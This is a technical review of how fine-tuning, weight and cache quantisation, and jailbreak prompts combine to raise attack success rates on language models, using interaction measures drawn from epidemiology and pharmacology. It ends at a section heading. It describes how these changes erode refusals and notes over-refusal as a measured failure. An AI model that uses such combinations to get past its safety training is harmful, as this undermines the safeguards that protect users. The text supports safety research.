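# Interaction effects between fine-tuning, quantisation and jailbreak prompts on language model safety

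## The three changes and how their effect on safety is measured

Fine-tuning, quantisation and jailbreak prompts are three changes that can make a language model's everyday use differ from its safety test. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on new data. Quantisation stores the model's weights with fewer bits, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. A jailbreak prompt is a harmful request worded so that a model answers it instead of refusing. The three often occur together, and an interaction effect is the part of their joint effect on safety that cannot be predicted from their separate effects.

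Typically, a developer trains a model, stores each of its weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine its output) in 16 bits, and counts how often this full-precision version refuses a list of harmful requests. The developer then publishes the weights, and somebody else trains them further for their own task. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) describes one such adaptation. A third party compresses, or quantises, the result to four bits per weight. Finally, users send prompts that were not on the developer's list, so the published safety figure was measured on different weights and different inputs from those now in use. Le (2026), in *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, lists task-specific fine-tuning and 4-bit compression among the changes that language models often undergo. Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization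 Should I Use?*, notes that most deployments of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, rely on quantised files.

The safety the developer measured comes largely from safety training. After its first round of training, a model simply continues text, harmful or not. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) names the established methods for changing that. Instruction tuning trains the model on requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on such comparisons without a separate reward model. When a request is harmful, the preferred reply is usually a refusal, so the model learns to decline. This habit is stored in the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, so anything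 that alters those weights can alter it.

### Fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning continues training on new examples and lets every weight move. For a large model this is expensive, and each new task produces another complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves an original weight matrix W₀ untouched and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as a correction:

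W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and the constant α sets the strength of the correction. B starts at zero, so training begins from the original model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA adjusts 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

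That figure describes the resources needed for training, but it does not limit how many weights can change, because the product BA generally has a non-zero entry in every position. A developer who merges the correction into W₀ before release, as Hu and colleagues recommend for speed, may therefore change all 16.8 million weights slightly.

*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to a base model that is already quantised. The base weights stay frozen in a 4-bit format, the software expands them to 16 bits whenever a calculation needs them, and training updates only the 16-bit LoRA matrices. This cuts the memory needed to fine-tune a model of 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to under 48, which fits on a single professional graphics card. It also makes the effects of fine-tuning and quantisation harder to separate, because the LoRA matrices are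 trained on top of rounded weights. Fine-tuning in 16 bits and quantising afterwards rounds the fine-tuned weights instead.

### Quantisation

Quantisation replaces each weight with a nearby value on a coarse grid. In its plainest form, which *The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (2025) sets out, it takes two steps:

q = round(w / s)  and  ŵ = s · q

Here w is the original weight, s is the step between neighbouring grid points, q is the whole number stored in the file, and ŵ is the value the model uses when it runs. If the step is 0.1 and the weight is 0.42, dividing gives 4.2, rounding gives 4, and multiplying back gives 0.4. The rounding error, which is the quantised weight minus the original, is −0.02. A weight of 0.38 also becomes 0.4, with an error of +0.02, so the file no longer records the difference between the two weights. Away from the ends of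 the grid, the error is at most half a step, here 0.05.

Using more bits makes the step smaller. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, calculate the step by dividing the largest absolute weight in a group by 2 to the power N − 1, where N is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is −0.8, four bits give a step of 0.8 / 8 = 0.1, as in the example. Eight bits give a step of 0.00625, and the weight of 0.42 becomes 0.41875. Kurt gives the general rule that, under the usual approximation, one extra bit cuts the variance of the error to about a quarter.

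One unusually large weight can greatly increase rounding error in this scheme, because it widens the step for every other weight in its group. Dettmers and colleagues describe the common remedy of splitting the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale. Many formats also store an offset so that the grid need not be centred on zero. QLoRA's 4-bit format spaces its grid points unevenly to match the bell-shaped distribution that trained weights usually have.

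Several names recur in the safety literature, and they do not all refer to the same sort of thing:

- Round-to-nearest, as *SEPTQ* (2026) defines it, moves each weight to the closest grid value and does nothing else.
- GPTQ, from Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022), in *GPTQ*, works through the model layer by layer and, after rounding some weights, adjusts those still unrounded to offset the error in the layer's output.
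- AWQ scales up the weights that multiply the largest internal signals before rounding them, and scales the signals down to match, which shrinks the relative error where it would matter most.
- GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp and can hold weights in any of a dozen or more block-wise schemes, from about two bits to eight, so "a GGUF model" does not yet identify a level of compression.
- Key-value cache quantisation, which Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *KIVI*, develop down to two bits, rounds the intermediate results that a model keeps in working memory for the text it has already processed.

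All but the last of these methods change the stored weights after training has finished, so they are usually called post-training quantisation. In quantisation-aware training, the model adapts to the coarse grid while it is still learning. Chen and colleagues put QLoRA in that class. GPTQ and AWQ also need some sample text, called calibration data, to measure the signals that run through the network. (Chen and colleagues list AWQ as needing no assisting dataset, but Lin and colleagues describe using a small calibration set to calculate average signal sizes.) Two people who quantise the same model with the same method and number of bits can therefore get different weights if their calibration data differ.

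### Jailbreak prompts

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define a jailbreak as a transformation that turns a base prompt, a harmful request in plain words, into another prompt. They count leaving the prompt unchanged as a special case, so the plain request and its jailbreak version are two settings of one factor. This suits experiments well, because an experimenter can pair the two versions of each request. The definition also covers attacks that change the system's configuration, such as its sampling settings, whereas a jailbreak prompt in the narrow sense changes only the input text.

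Jailbreak prompts can come from a fixed public set or from an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that succeed against the particular model under test. *JailbreakBench* (2024), an open benchmark, archives jailbreak prompts so that different groups can run the same ones. When every version of a model receives the same fixed set, any difference in the replies comes from the version or from chance. An adaptive attack changes the prompts for each model, so the resulting success rate reflects both the model and the effort put into the search.

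Fixed prompt sets also have a weakness, because their prompts were written or optimised against a particular model, which may not be the one being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues separate direct attacks, built on the target model itself, from transfer attacks, built on a different one. A prompt optimised on the full-precision original is a direct attack on that model but a transfer attack on its 4-bit copy. If the prompt fails on the copy, the copy may be safer, or the prompt may just be less well suited to it.

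### Judges, attack success and refusal

A judge, which can be a person or a program, assesses each reply together with the original harmful request and scores it 1 if it meets the criterion for harm and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test prompts whose replies score 1.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses three kinds of automatic judge, which together cover most of current practice. Keyword matching looks for stock refusal phrases and counts the jailbreak as a success if it finds none. A trained classifier gives the reply a risk score and counts anything above 0.5 as a success. A language model follows a written rubric, StrongREJECT, to decide whether the reply is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply scores (specificity + convincingness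 − 2) / 8 and counts as a success if the result is above 0.5, so a reply rated 3 on both, which scores exactly 0.5, does not count.

A keyword judge can therefore count a vague or garbled reply as a successful attack when the rubric counts it as a failure. Human judges also have to decide how to classify such replies. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) used annotators who could label a reply safe, unsafe, ambiguous or an error, the last for gibberish and repeated text. So the refusal rate, the share of replies that decline, is not simply 100% minus the ASR. The difference matters particularly for compressed models, because one that can no longer write a coherent answer neither refuses nor helps. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies nonetheless equate safety with refusal,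 which other researchers increasingly dispute.

The definition of ASR also includes the number of attempts. Many studies allow several replies or rewordings per request and count the request as a success if any attempt succeeds, so the ASR is a share of requests rather than replies. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with p = 0.01, where the same model has an ASR of 1% with one attempt and about 60% with ninety.

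A model that refused every prompt would have an ASR of zero but would be useless, so studies also measure over-refusal, which *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as declining to give a helpful answer when a safe one is possible. Its examples include the question "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?" Measuring over-refusal requires a separate set of harmless prompts and a separate judge. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) explains that a harm classifier would correctly label the refusal of a harmless question "safe" and so miss the over-refusal. The paper uses a harm classifier for ASR and refusal-phrase matching for over-refusal, but acknowledges that phrase matching works poorly on models that have not learned to refuse in standard wording.

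### The eight cells

Fine-tuning and weight quantisation change the model before it receives a prompt, while a jailbreak prompt changes only the input. Key-value cache quantisation changes neither the weights nor the prompt, but it is part of how the model runs, so it belongs with weight quantisation. A build is one specific version of a model, with its weights, quantisation format and software. Testing every combination therefore requires four builds (the original, one fine-tuned, one quantised, and one both fine-tuned and quantised), each given the same requests with and without the jailbreak prompt.

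Each of the three changes is either present or absent, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The letter p followed by three digits denotes the attack success rate in a cell. The digits stand for fine-tuning, quantisation and jailbreak prompt, in that order, and each is 1 if the change is present and 0 if it is absent.

| Build | Plain harmful requests | Same requests as jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
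| Original, full precision | p000 | p001 |
| Original, quantised | p010 | p011 |
| Fine-tuned, full precision | p100 | p101 |
| Fine-tuned, quantised | p110 | p111 |

Each p is the underlying rate over all the requests of interest, and the ASR on a finite list of prompts estimates it. The cells p100, p010 and p001 each differ from p000 by a single change, and the other four combine two or three changes. A developer usually tests p000, and perhaps p001, but a jailbreak prompt sent to the compressed, fine-tuned copy falls under p111.

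The digits show which changes are present but not their order, so a QLoRA model and a model fine-tuned in 16 bits and then compressed with GPTQ both fall under p110 and p111. The digits also leave out the kind or degree of each change. An 8-bit model and a 2-bit model are both labelled p010, and a model fine-tuned on protein data has the same label, p100, as one fine-tuned on harmful examples. To compare two figures from the same cell, a reader needs to know the training data, quantisation format, prompt set, judge and number of attempts behind each.

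## What it means for safety effects to interact

An interaction is the part of a joint effect that cannot be predicted from the separate effects. This definition does not specify how to make the prediction. Several methods are reasonable, and they can give opposite answers about whether a combination is worse or better than expected, even when applied to the same four attack success rates.

A hypothetical test of fine-tuning and quantisation shows how. It uses only plain harmful requests, so the cell labels here omit the third digit, which stands for the jailbreak prompt and would always be 0.

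| Model | Full precision | Quantised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | p00 = 5% | p01 = 10% |
| Fine-tuned | p10 = 15% | p11 = 25% |

Fine-tuning alone adds 10 percentage points to the original's ASR, and quantisation alone adds 5. If the two effects simply add up, a model with both changes should have an ASR of 5 + 10 + 5 = 20%. The actual rate is 25%, and the interaction contrast is the difference:

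p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = 25 − 15 − 10 + 5 = 5 percentage points

VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Attributing Effects to Interactions*, call this the standard interaction contrast on the additive scale. A positive value means that the combination is super-additive, and a negative value means that it is sub-additive. Quantisation adds 10 points to the fine-tuned model and 5 to the original, while fine-tuning adds 15 points at low precision and 10 at full precision. Both differences are 5 points, so the contrast cannot show which change makes the other worse.

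A forecast from separate tests would miss the interaction. The model with both changes has an attack success rate (ASR) 20 percentage points above the original's. In the decomposition that VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen propose, 10 of those points come from fine-tuning alone, 5 from quantisation alone and 5 from the interaction, which is a quarter of the increase.

### The same four rates on other scales

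One can also multiply risk ratios instead of adding percentage points. Fine-tuning triples the original model's ASR and quantisation doubles it, so without interaction the two together would raise it sixfold, to 30%. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, a guide for epidemiologists, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) measure interaction on this scale as (p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01), where 1 means no interaction. Here the value is 0.83, so the same result is super-additive but sub-multiplicative.

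Odds ratios work similarly but use the odds, p / (1 − p), instead of the rate. An ASR of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Fine-tuning multiplies these odds by 3.35 and quantisation by 2.11. Multiplying by both gives odds of 0.373, an ASR of about 27%, so the observed 25% is again lower than predicted.

Pharmacologists often use a rule called Bliss independence, or independent action. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* explains it with an organism that can die from either of two compounds, which perhaps affect different vital systems. If the compounds act independently, the fraction that survives both is the product of the fractions that survive each. In a safety test, a request "survives" if the reply is not harmful. *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* expresses each effect relative to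 an untreated control, and the original model plays that part here. It handles 95 of every 100 requests safely. The fine-tuned model handles 85 safely and the quantised model 90, so the prediction for both changes is 95 × (85/95) × (90/95) = 80.5 safe replies and an ASR of about 19.5%. This is slightly below the additive prediction because a request that either change would make unsafe counts only once. (Applying the rule to the raw rates of 15% and 10% gives 23.5%, because it counts the original's own failures twice.)

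| Scale | What stays constant if there is no interaction | Predicted ASR | Observed 25% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent action (Bliss) | The proportion of safe replies each change leaves safe | 19.5% | higher |
| Additive | The percentage points each change adds | 20% | higher |
| Odds ratio | The factor by which each change multiplies the odds | 27.1% | lower |
| Risk ratio | The factor by which each change multiplies the ASR | 30% | lower |

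The Bliss calculation is the risk-ratio calculation applied to safe replies instead of harmful ones. Multiplying risk ratios therefore predicts a harmful-reply rate of 30% if the researcher counts harmful replies, but 19.5% if they count safe ones. Multiplying odds ratios gives the same prediction either way.

Some papers publish only ratios, without the four rates. The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) recovers the direction of the additive interaction from them:

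RERI = RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1 = 5 − 3 − 2 + 1 = 1

RR11 is the risk ratio for both changes together, and the other two are for each change alone. RERI equals the interaction contrast divided by p00, so the two always have the same sign, but the size of RERI depends on the original model's ASR. With the same contrast of 5 points and an original ASR of 1%, RERI would be 5. Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) note that odds ratios can replace risk ratios in this formula when the outcome is rare enough. The outcome is not rare enough in the example, and using odds ratios would give an RERI of 1.87.

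It is safer to check a paper's formula than to rely on the name it gives the method. *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism*, a laboratory study of two plant extracts, reports a "Bliss" score but calculates the expected effect as the first effect plus the second minus the control. This is the additive prediction, which would be 20% here.

### Which scale to use

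The additive scale is useful for working out how many more harmful replies a combination will produce. Suppose a company runs both the original and the fine-tuned model, each receives 1,000 harmful requests, and the company can keep only one at full precision. Quantising the original adds 50 harmful replies and quantising the fine-tuned model adds 100, so the company should keep the fine-tuned model at full precision. Comparing risk ratios would lead to the opposite choice, because quantisation doubles the original's ASR but multiplies the fine-tuned model's by only 1.67.

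VanderWeele and Knol make this argument with data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The additive contrast is almost 3 percentage points above zero, while the risk-ratio measure is 0.78, below 1. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives than starting with non-smokers' homes, although the risk ratio for asbestos is higher among non-smokers. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman had long argued for judging interaction as a departure from additive effects. The 2007 STROBE statement, a reporting guideline for observational studies, described a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions (quoted in Thompson and Zhao, 2020, *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*).

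The additive scale works badly when rates are high, as they can be with jailbreak prompts. If the original model has an ASR of 40%, the fine-tuned model 80% and the quantised model 70%, the additive prediction for a model with both changes is 110%. Any result is then sub-additive, whatever happens inside the model. Predictions based on risk ratios can also exceed 100%, but those based on odds ratios cannot.

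Ratios may also carry over better from one setting to another. VanderWeele and Knol cite an analysis of 125 meta-analyses in which the effect varied significantly between studies in 47% of cases when measured as a risk difference and 35% when measured as an odds ratio. They caution that the gap may reflect differences in statistical power. If the gap is real and also holds for language models, an odds ratio from one prompt set would predict results on another better than a difference in percentage points would. Medical data can't establish this for language models, but researchers could test it.

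The scale on which researchers measure interaction often depends on their software's defaults. Logistic regression, the usual model for yes-or-no outcomes, produces an interaction on the odds scale by default. VanderWeele and Knol describe a review of 75 epidemiological studies in which 61% assessed interaction or effect modification and only one reported an additive measure. They recommend reporting both additive and multiplicative results. If both changes affect the outcome, the absence of an interaction on the additive scale implies an interaction on the risk-ratio scale, and vice versa. A report that two changes "interact" is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the scale. Publishing all four rates is most useful, because readers can then calculate whichever measure they need.

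### Changes that come in degrees

Bliss independence is the natural way to test whether two changes cause failure independently. *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* argues that it has a sound basis in probability if a drug's effect is read as the chance that a cell or organism dies. The best-known weakness of Bliss independence is that it can indicate an interaction between a drug and itself.

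*The many dimensions of combination therapy*, a review of antibiotic combinations, explains the objection with a "sham experiment", in which a researcher means to add a second drug but accidentally adds more of the first. A sound definition of "no interaction" should predict the result exactly. Fine-tuning is closely analogous, since 200 training steps followed by another 200 on the same data are just 400 steps. Suppose 200 steps raise the ASR from 5% to 6% and 400 steps raise it to 15%. Bliss independence predicts only 7% for two lots of 200, so fine-tuning would appear to interact with itself. Simulations in *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations* confirm that such results depend on the shape of the dose-response curve. Under Bliss, truly additive combinations appeared weaker than expected when the effect rose gently with dose, and stronger than expected when it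 rose steeply.

Loewe additivity avoids the problem by comparing doses instead of effects. It predicts that a combination will reach a given effect when

d1 / D1 + d2 / D2 = 1

Here d1 and d2 are the amounts of each drug in the combination, and D1 and D2 are the amounts of each that would produce the same effect alone. A sum below 1 means the combination needs less of the drugs than expected, so they reinforce each other.

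For a language model, suppose that 400 training steps alone bring the ASR to 15%, and that cutting an 8-bit model to 4 bits does the same. A model with 200 training steps and 6-bit weights has had half of each "dose", so Loewe additivity also predicts an ASR of 15%. The calculation needs a curve for each change alone, measured at several numbers of steps and several bit widths, so it cannot be done from the four rates in the first table. It also cannot be done for a jailbreak prompt that is either present or absent, or for a single downloaded fine-tuned model, because neither has a half dose.

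Even with dose-response curves, bit width is hard to use as a dose because the result depends on how it is measured. If the dose is the number of bits removed, 6-bit weights are halfway between 8-bit and 4-bit weights. But each extra bit cuts the variance of the rounding error to about a quarter, so 6-bit weights have about one-sixteenth of the error variance of 4-bit weights. If the dose is that variance, the sum is about 0.56 instead of 1. If the model does reach 15%, the result is additive by the first measure and strongly synergistic by the second. Training steps are a more natural unit of dose, provided that the data and training settings stay the same.

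*Statistical determination of synergy* gives a hypothetical counterexample to Loewe additivity. Two drugs have identical dose-response curves but attack different receptors, and the cell dies only if both sets of receptors are damaged. Loewe additivity would show no interaction, although the drugs clearly help each other. The antibiotic review concludes that neither rule is right in general, because each rests on a different assumption about how the drugs act.

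### Interactions that a change of scale can remove

Researchers often use the ASR as a proxy for something they cannot observe directly, such as how strongly a model is disposed to refuse. A refusal margin is a hypothetical continuous score for how far a model is from complying with a given prompt. The model refuses if the margin is above zero and complies if it is below.

Suppose that margins are normally distributed across requests with a standard deviation of 1. An ASR of 5% then implies an average margin of 1.64, because 5% of that distribution lies below zero. The fine-tuned model's 15% implies an average of 1.04, and the quantised model's 10% implies 1.28. Fine-tuning has therefore lowered the average margin by 0.61, and quantisation has lowered it by 0.36. If these reductions add up, the average margin with both changes is 0.67 and the predicted ASR is 25.0%, which matches the observed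 rate. There is then no interaction on the margin scale. The 5-point interaction in ASR arose because the second reduction starts from a lower average margin, where more requests lie just above zero.

An interaction is removable if some monotone change of scale, which keeps the rates in the same order, makes the effects additive. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrated how the choice of scale matters with a hypothetical memory experiment in which recall fell faster over time in one condition than in another. He converted the same recall rates into "quality of information" with four different curves. Two kept the interaction, one removed it and one reversed it. Knowing that the curve is S-shaped, like a cumulative normal distribution, is not enough to tell which result is correct unless its exact form is also known, because an S-curve steepens in some parts and flattens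 in others.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, found that psychologists rarely considered this. They examined 66 significant two-by-two interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as impossible to remove. In a survey of 100 psychology students and academics, four recognised a removable interaction as such.

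Their warning applies to claims about hidden processes, so it is compatible with the epidemiologists' case for counting harm. At the rates in the example, the company still gets 5 more harmful replies per 100 requests than an additive forecast would give. But it cannot conclude that quantisation weakens a fine-tuned model's disposition to refuse more than it weakens the original model's.

A crossover interaction supports a stronger conclusion. Suppose quantisation still raises the original model's ASR from 5% to 10% but lowers the fine-tuned model's from 15% to 12%. The contrast is 12 − 15 − 10 + 5 = −8 points. Any monotone scale keeps 10 above 5 and 12 below 15, so quantisation has opposite effects on the two models on all such scales. VanderWeele and Knol describe a real case from a breast cancer trial, in which patients under 50 with low progesterone receptor levels did better without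 tamoxifen, while all other groups did better with it. In such cases, the right choice depends on the group even if there is enough treatment for everyone.

A graph can hide a crossover, so a researcher has to check the effect of each factor at both settings of the other. In this example, fine-tuning raises the ASR at both levels of precision, from 5% to 15% without quantisation and from 10% to 12% with it. Quantisation, however, raises the ASR of the original model and lowers that of the fine-tuned one. Its average effect is also hard to interpret, because it is +1 percentage point here but can become negative on a scale that stretches the higher rates. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) makes the more general claim that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two analysis of variance is always uninterpretable.

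If quantisation leaves the original model's ASR at 0% and raises the fine-tuned model's from 15% to 25%, no monotone scale can make the two effects equal. But this conclusion depends on the true effect in the original model being exactly zero, which is hard to establish. Even if none of 100 requests succeeds, the underlying rate could be as high as about 3%. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions "borderline nonremovable" and warn against making stronger claims based on a condition that is too easy or too hard. Safety tests with plain requests easily create such a condition, because a well-trained model may refuse them all.

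### Three changes at once

With a jailbreak prompt as a third factor, the three-way contrast measures how much the interaction between two changes depends on the third:

(p111 − p101 − p011 + p001) − (p110 − p100 − p010 + p000)

The first bracket is the contrast between fine-tuning and quantisation for jailbreak prompts, and the second is the same contrast for plain requests. Pairing the factors differently gives the same number.

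Suppose that the ASR is 5% with no changes, 10% with any one, 20% with any two and 35% with all three. The contrast between fine-tuning and quantisation is 35 − 20 − 20 + 10 = 5 points with the jailbreak prompt and 20 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 5 points without it, so the three-way contrast is zero. Yet each change alone adds only 5 points, and a forecast from single changes would be 20%. The total departure from additivity is therefore 15 points:

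p111 − p100 − p010 − p001 + 2 × p000 = 35 − 10 − 10 − 10 + 10 = 15

The total departure always equals the sum of the three pairwise contrasts, each measured with the remaining factor absent, plus the three-way contrast. Here it is 5 + 5 + 5 + 0, so tests of every pair would have predicted the 35% exactly, without testing all three together. Research on drug combinations has separate names for the total departure and the three-way contrast. *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli* calls the total departure the "net" interaction and calls what remains after subtracting all the smaller combinations the "emergent" interaction. *High-throughput characterization of bacterial responses to complex mixtures of chemical pollutants* makes the same distinction for mixtures of chemicals.

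The three-way contrast also depends on the scale. On the risk-ratio scale, each change in the example doubles the ASR and each pair quadruples it, so no pair interacts. All three together should then raise it eightfold, to 40%, so the observed 35% implies a three-way interaction. On the additive scale, every pair interacts but there is no three-way interaction. Bacterial studies such as *When more is less* calculate the three-way term from products of relative growth instead of sums.

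Confusing total departure with a three-way interaction can change what a study appears to have found. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested how three kinds of instruction affect the code that language models write. Prompts could require an output format (JSON or XML), assign the model a persona, and stress the urgency of the task. Each factor had three settings, including "none", which gave 27 conditions. The researchers ran five OpenAI models on 164 programming problems in every condition and recorded the share they solved. They defined the "three-way interaction" as

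I = Y_actual − (Y_base + Δ_format + Δ_persona + Δ_urgency)

where Y is the share solved and each Δ is the change from the baseline when only one instruction is present. Writing each Δ as the single-instruction rate minus the baseline gives Y111 − Y100 − Y010 − Y001 + 2 × Y000, which is the total departure from additivity.

For GPT-4o-mini, Jadhav and colleagues report an average of −7.6 points over the eight combinations of all three instructions. Their published averages allow us to split this figure into about −10.0 points from format and urgency together, +1.3 from format and persona, and +1.1 from persona and urgency. The average three-way contrast is approximately zero for this model and about +1 for the larger GPT-4o, where they report −4.2. Their conclusion that single-instruction tests can mislead still stands, but on these averages the misleading results come mainly from format and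 urgency, and testing instructions in pairs would have revealed this.

The word "degradation" can describe a shortfall from the additive prediction even when performance is close to baseline. The researchers' most extreme combination for GPT-4o-mini used JSON, an expert persona and moderate urgency. The additive prediction was 85.4%, and the model solved 73.2%, which is 12.2 points lower but almost level with the 73.8% it solved with no added instructions. Format and urgency each helped alone, but their gains did not accumulate. The researchers left the reasoning model o3-mini out of this analysis because of ceiling effects. It solved 59.8% at baseline and single factors added 20 to 30 points each, so three such effects would predict at least 119.8%.

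### From a statistical interaction to a cause

A contrast above zero describes how four rates compare, but whether it supports a causal claim depends on how the researcher obtained the models. Knol and VanderWeele (2012), in *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction*, distinguish effect modification, where the effect of intervening on one factor differs across groups, from interaction, which concerns the effect of intervening on two factors. VanderWeele and Knol's tutorial illustrates the difference with a drug that works better in people with a certain hair colour. Hair colour may help a doctor choose whom to treat, but if it merely accompanies the gene responsible, dyeing a patient's hair will not make the drug work better.

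A researcher might download 20 fine-tuned models and 20 original ones, quantise them all, and find that the fine-tuned group loses more safety. If the fine-tuned models also tend to be smaller, their size could be the reason. The finding would still help somebody decide which models to keep at full precision, but it would not show that fine-tuning makes quantisation more harmful. To show that, the researcher would have to fine-tune and quantise the same original model, or otherwise rule out other differences between the models.

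Some requests may get a harmful reply only when both changes are present. VanderWeele and Knol give conditions under which the failure rates alone prove that such requests exist. Without further assumptions, p11 must be greater than p10 + p01, or equivalently RERI must exceed 1. The opening example narrowly misses this condition, because 25% equals 15% + 10% and RERI is exactly 1. The fine-tuned model could fail on 15% of requests and the quantised model on a separate 10%, which would account for the full 25%. If neither change ever makes any request safer, any RERI above zero is enough. The 5% of requests that the original model fails on must then also fail in both altered models, so single changes explain at most 15 + 10 − 5 = 20% of requests, and at least 5% need both.

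That assumption is doubtful for quantisation, which might garble an answer that was previously harmful. With language models, researchers can avoid the assumption by sending the same request to all four builds and seeing which ones give a harmful reply. Medical researchers can't do the same, because they can't observe one patient both with and without exposure to asbestos. If a model's replies vary at random, researchers need to send the request to each build several times.

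A request may fail only when both changes are made, even if neither change affects the other inside the model. VanderWeele and Knol describe a disease that requires two independent stages, each with a probability of 1%. One exposure doubles the probability of the first stage, and another raises that of the second stage to 5%. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. The contrast is positive, so some people must fall ill only if they have both exposures, yet neither exposure alters what the other does. The same would happen in a language model if a harmful reply required two separate safeguards to fail, and fine-tuning weakened one while quantisation weakened the other. A contrast of zero does not prove independence either, because two changes that affect each other can still produce rates that happen to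 add up.

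## How the changes could combine inside a model

Attack success rates measure only a model's replies, so several different processes inside the model could produce the same eight rates. The proposed explanations fall into three groups. In the threshold explanation, every change lowers the same refusal margin, and the model gives a harmful reply when that margin falls below zero. In the weight-space explanation, fine-tuning and quantisation each make small changes to the weights, which can strengthen or cancel each other. In the shared-mechanism explanation, weight changes and jailbreak prompts disrupt the same component of the model, for example whatever makes it open a reply with a refusal. More than one explanation can be true of the same model, but each makes predictions that an experiment could contradict.

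### The threshold account

Suppose again that refusal margins follow a normal curve across requests, with a standard deviation of 1, and that fine-tuning, quantisation and a jailbreak prompt each lower the average margin by 0.7. A well-trained model starts at an average of 2.0, so 2.3% of requests fall below zero. One change lowers the average to 1.3 and raises the ASR to 9.7%. Two changes lower the average to 0.6 and raise the ASR to 27.4%, and all three lower the average to −0.1 and raise the ASR to 54.0%. Adding the three separate increases to the starting 2.3% would give 24.5%, less than half the 54.0% calculated here.

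The same three shifts look quite different from other starting points:

| Changes made | Average margin starts at 2.0 | Starts at 0.7 | Starts at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 24.2% | 69.1% |
| Any one | 9.7% | 50.0% | 88.5% |
| Any two | 27.4% | 75.8% | 97.1% |
| All three | 54.0% | 91.9% | 99.5% |
| Additive prediction for two | 17.1% | 75.8% | 107.8% |

In the strong model, two changes together move more requests past zero than the sum of what each moves alone. The combined number equals that sum in the middle model and is smaller in the weak one. The changes don't interact on the margin, since each lowers it by 0.7 regardless of the other. The results differ because the same shift moves more requests past zero where the normal curve is denser.

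If the curve is normal and its spread stays constant, two changes that both lower the margin are super-additive when the ASR with neither and the ASR with both sum to less than 100%, and sub-additive when they sum to more. Safety tests on plain requests mostly fall in the first case, so this account predicts super-additive results there by default. In the strong model, pairwise interactions account for nearly all of the excess. Each pairwise contrast is 10.3 points, and the three-way contrast is −1.5.

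A jailbreak prompt and the rounding errors from quantisation could both act on the same quantity, the model's margin. *MCEL* (2026), a study of neural networks that tolerate hardware errors, defines a classifier's margin as a function of both its weights and its input, so a disturbance in either can push it below zero. *QuantiBias* (2026) applies the idea to quantised language models, which kept refusing overtly harmful requests at low precision but produced more stereotypes in open-ended text. The paper suggests that refusal has a wide margin because safety training directly rewards it, whereas models were never directly trained not to volunteer stereotypes. If that is right, a jailbreak prompt that narrows the margin on harmful requests should make refusals vulnerable to the same quantisation that did no harm before.

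Margins that lie close together would also explain sudden failures. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) reduced the precision of the key-value cache without changing the weights, and measured what share of the full-precision model's refusals turned into compliance. For Gemma-2-9B, the share was 0.8% at three bits and 91.8% at two. They attribute such jumps to narrow refusal margins, and report that models whose safety features are more widely distributed degrade gradually.

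One of their results is hard to explain with a single margin. At two bits, Yi-1.5-9B lost 54.9% of its refusals of unsafe prompts, but its refusal rate on safe prompts rose from 2.0% to 85.2%. If compression only lowered the margin, the model should have refused fewer prompts of both kinds. Unless the replies were too garbled to classify, it had lost much of its ability to distinguish safe prompts from unsafe ones, which a uniform shift would not cause.

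Attack success rates alone can also contradict the account, at least in its simple form. Suppose the original model has an ASR of 10%, each of two changes alone raises it to 30%, and both together raise it to 40%. The normal curve with equal spread predicts 59%. Some other curve could still fit those four numbers, so a stronger test is whether one curve fits all eight cells. If quantisation raised the ASR on plain requests but lowered it on jailbreak prompts, this crossover interaction would rule out every such curve.

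### Whether quantisation shifts, shrinks or scatters the margin

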